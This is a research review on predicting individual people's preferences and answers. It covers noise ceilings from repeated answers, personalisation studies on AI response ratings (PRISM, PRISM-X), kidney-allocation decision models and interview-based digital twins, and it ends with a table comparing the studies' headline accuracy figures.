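Researchers can estimate the highest score any model could expect from how often the person repeats their answers. Suppose someone answers a set of questions twice and gives the same answer 85% of the time. Assume that they have a usual choice on every question, that each answer matches it with the same probability q, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. The two answers agree when both match the usual choice or both depart from it:

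agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.85 and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.837) / 2 = 0.918

Each answer therefore matches the usual choice about 92% of the time. A model does best by predicting the usual choice every time, so no model can be expected to score above about 92%, though one might by luck on a short test.

This figure is optimistic because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. Suppose instead that the person always gives the same answer to 70% of the questions and flips a coin on the other 30%. Their two sets of answers still agree 85% of the time, since half of the coin flips match. But a model can only guess the coin flips, so its expected score is at most 85%. For any other mixture of easy and hard questions with the same 85% agreement, the ceiling is between 85% and 92%. The kidney participants mostly departed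 from their usual answers on close calls, so their ceiling was probably below the one the formula gives.

The independence assumption can also fail. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is. If their priorities change between the two occasions, they will agree with themselves less often, and the formula will give too low a ceiling for a model tested within one session.

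The response stability that Keswani and colleagues report for the kidney study measures how often a person's answers match their more common answer to the same question. It is therefore already an estimate of q and doesn't belong in this formula. At a response stability of 0.85, a person asked the same question twice would give the same answer only about 75% of the time. Entering 0.85 as the agreement rate would wrongly raise the ceiling from 85% to 92%.

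Response stability also comes out too high when there are few repeats, because researchers pick the more common answer after seeing the results. Participants in that study saw each repeated scenario six to ten times. Someone who flipped a coin every time would have an average response stability of 0.66 after six answers and 0.62 after ten, instead of 0.50. The researchers had also built the repeated scenarios to be easy or hard, so they weren't typical questions.

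### How little personal information added for AI responses

Chen and colleagues used a protocol much like the one above on PRISM, the dataset in which people rated several AI responses to the same message. Their baseline, a linear model with the same weights for everyone, ranked 65.8% of response pairs in the same order as the person did. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

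| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which AI models the person had tended to like | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add importance ratings, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add nothing personal, but use a more flexible model for everyone | +1.11 |

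A gain of 0.13 points means getting about one more pair right in every 770. Only the gain from written comments was statistically significant, and it too could be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues made 12 such comparisons without correcting for the number. The more flexible model improved accuracy more than eight times as much without using any information about the person being tested.

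Personal weights slightly improved predictions of how high a person's ratings would be, but not of which response the person would prefer. A study that reported only rating error would have made personalisation look more useful for predicting choices than it was.

Participants had a median of six conversations each, with about four rated responses per conversation. The researchers also ran a version that used only a person's earlier conversations to predict later ones, as a real system would have to. Accuracy did not clearly rise with the number of earlier conversations, but nobody had more than six.

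### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer an AI model trained on their own ratings. They re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later and had each of them talk to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people picked each version's first reply as the best of the four.

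| Version | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment learned from this person's | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Ordinary model given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. The personal adjustment added about three percentage points to the share of first choices, a gain of borderline statistical significance. After full conversations, people rated the personalised version 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the version trained on everyone, a small but significant difference. When they ranked the four versions, the difference was not significant.

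People's preferences had not obviously changed. When shown the description of a good AI model they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the small margin: the version trained on everyone was already partly personalised. If people asked about the same topics as before, a model that had learned what people want on those topics would suit them even if it had no information about who they were.

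The poor results from written descriptions are only weak evidence against using a person's account. The versions that used descriptions wrote shorter replies, people tended to pick longer ones, and much of the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. The models were also fairly small, and a stronger one might make better use of a description.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics and their own statements about their values and what they wanted from AI. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite of the four versions 40% of the time when it read the conversations the person had had, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and always naming the most popular version about a third of the time. But GPT-4o's rankings of the versions, averaged over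 all participants, correlated at 0.98 with the human rankings. A simulation can therefore reproduce a population's preferences while being almost no use for predicting those of any one member.

### Why narrow tasks suit personal models

A personal weight is useful only if the error in estimating it is small compared with how much people differ. Chen and colleagues simulated people with realistic differences in how much they liked long responses, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between the weights estimated from two halves of each person's conversations. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with the amount of data, a person would need about 60 conversations, or more than 200 rated responses, before their own estimated weight was as trustworthy as the average for everyone.

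Each kidney participant in the data that Cousins and colleagues analysed gave more than 300 answers about the same four or five features. Those answers were also easier to learn from than choices between AI responses, because the features varied independently and the model used exactly the facts that the person saw. Two AI responses can differ in many ways at once, and researchers have to guess which differences the reader noticed. People also seemed to apply different weights in different conversations, so more data about one topic might not have helped with another.

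This makes it plausible that personal models do better in narrow tasks, but the roughly 90% accuracy on kidney choices does not prove it. Cousins and colleagues fitted each model to one person and did not report how well a model of the average person would have done. Boerstler and colleagues found that models of different people agreed on about 80% of pairs, so a model of someone else might have predicted many of the same choices.

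### New cases and new settings

Holding out a random sample of a person's answers tests the model only on choices like those it was trained on. Someone who wants to use the model for other kinds of choices needs other tests.

| What changes | Example for a kidney model |
|---|---|
| Only the case | Another random pair of patients |
| The range of values | Patients with four dependents, when the person saw at most two |
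| The description | A paragraph about each patient instead of a table |
| The setting | Livers instead of kidneys, or real patients |
| The time | The same kind of question a year later |

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested their method on 55 scenarios in a study of kitchen decisions. Fourteen resembled the examples their software started from, and the other 41 introduced new objects, new dietary limits or scenes outside the kitchen. The method scored 84% on the familiar scenarios and 87% on the unfamiliar ones. The two alternatives also did better on the unfamiliar scenarios, one of them by 19 points, so those scenarios were probably easier. The scores therefore don't measure how much accuracy the method loses in new settings.

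The researchers also designed the unfamiliar scenarios to test the same seven preferences, such as whether someone prefers hot or cold drinks. This checks whether software can recognise a known preference in a new situation, but not whether people still have that preference in it. A person might give great weight to waiting time when allocating a kidney, because dialysis can keep patients alive while they wait, but much less when allocating a liver.

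In PRISM-X, people also discussed their emotional wellbeing, which was not a topic in the original dataset. The trained versions kept their advantage, with no detectable difference from the familiar topics. But most of that advantage came from other people's ratings, so the result is better evidence about whether general preferences carry over than about whether personal ones do.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict a person's later survey answers from the ones they gave before 2023. The model was most accurate on questions that most people answered alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and least accurate on questions that divided people and for unusual respondents. A personal model is most needed in those harder cases, because a model of the average person would fail there too.

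*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, as improving predictions for participants and experiments that were not in its training data. Better predictions for new people don't show whether priorities learned from one person in one setting will predict that person's choices in another.

### Predicting people from long interviews

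Some researchers give a language model a large amount of information about a person instead of fitting weights. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. The participants then completed surveys and played economic games for money. They repeated these two weeks later so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was.

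The best-known result from the original 2024 analysis is that the simulations were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means that their accuracy was 85% of the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that they got 85% of answers right.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and now lead with the raw figures. The last two columns of the table adjust these figures for people's own consistency. One divides each score by that consistency. The other shows how much of the distance each method covers between the score for always giving the most common answer and people's own consistency.

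| Prediction based on | Answers matched | Share of own consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by consistency makes every method look good, even one that ignores the person and scores 75%. The last column better shows how much a method has learned about the person. Neither adjustment has a true maximum of 100%, because a person's second set of answers contains errors too. In the earlier example, where the person gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases, a perfect model would match 92% of their answers, which is 108% of their consistency.

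For questions with ordered answers, the researchers also correct the correlation between predictions and answers:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of the person × consistency of the model)

Consistency here is a correlation between two sets of answers. People's was 0.76, and the figures imply that the model's was about 0.98, so correcting for inconsistency raises the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the model's predictions would track people's opinions if both answered without noise. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model has understood the person, while the uncorrected figure is the right one for predicting the person's next actual answer.

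Personal information clearly helped here, unlike in the PRISM results. When the researchers trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Two hours of conversation and a long survey contain far more about a person than six short chats do. The interviews also stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A full two hours may not be necessary, since the interview simulations still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

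The economic games are a closer parallel to a decision model, because people's choices had consequences. The interviews did not help predict those choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A rich account of someone's life and opinions therefore predicted their survey answers much better than how they would divide money. The researchers link this to the model's tendency to maximise earnings more than people do.

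*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replaced the interview with a long questionnaire. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions, and a language model used most of their answers to predict the rest. The model's accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. When people repeated the questions about two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The model's accuracy hardly changed with the other language models tested or with fine-tuning.

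The average hides some large errors on medical questions. One question asked whether people would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to prevent a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their simulated counterparts did. Anyone using such a model for kidney decisions would need to test it on kidney decisions.

### Comparing the headline figures

The table gives each study's main result, along with two results from earlier sections. "Answers per person" refers to the information the model had about each person before the test.

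| Study | Task | Answers per person | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins and colleagues | Choosing between two kidney patients | About 230 to 270 choices | 50% (chance) | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues | Choosing who receives donated food | 40 to 150 choices | 78% (handwritten rule) | 83% |
| Ellis and Huang | Choosing between lotteries | 13 choices | 65% (no personal information) | 74% |
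| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Moral dilemmas and films | 19 choices, plus corrections | Choices alone | −0.7 to +4.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordering AI responses | About 6 conversations | 65.8% (same weights for everyone) | 65.9% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Being chosen as the best of four AI replies | About 6 conversations | 28.5% (trained on everyone) | 31.8% |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian | Familiar kitchen decisions | Up to 5 opening questions, plus feedback | 70% (open-ended questioning) | 84% |
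| Park and colleagues | Survey answers | Two-hour interview and a survey | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% |
| Toubia and colleagues | Experiments and purchases | About 400 survey answers | 59.2% (random guessing) | 71.7% |

Most of the figures in the last column can't be compared with one another. The results of Park and colleagues and of Toubia and colleagues look almost the same, but Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. Random guessing scores 59% on their measure and 35% on the survey that Park and colleagues used. Their adjusted figures, 85% from the original interview study and 88% for the questionnaire, can't be compared with each other for the same reason, and neither can be compared with the raw 90% for kidney choices. The result from Kirk and colleagues measures popularity, not accuracy.

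The difference between 90% for kidney patients and 66% for AI responses is partly due to how hard the questions are. Many random pairs of patients are easy to choose between because one patient is better on nearly everything the person cares about, while two competent replies to the same message are often close.

Comparing each result with its own baseline is safer, though the baselines differ too. Only three rows compare accuracy with and without personal information. That information raised accuracy by about 0.1 points for AI responses, 9 for lotteries and 13.5 for survey answers. Researchers could make the same comparison for kidneys without recruiting anyone. For each participant, they could fit a model to everyone else in the existing data and test it on that participant's held-out choices.
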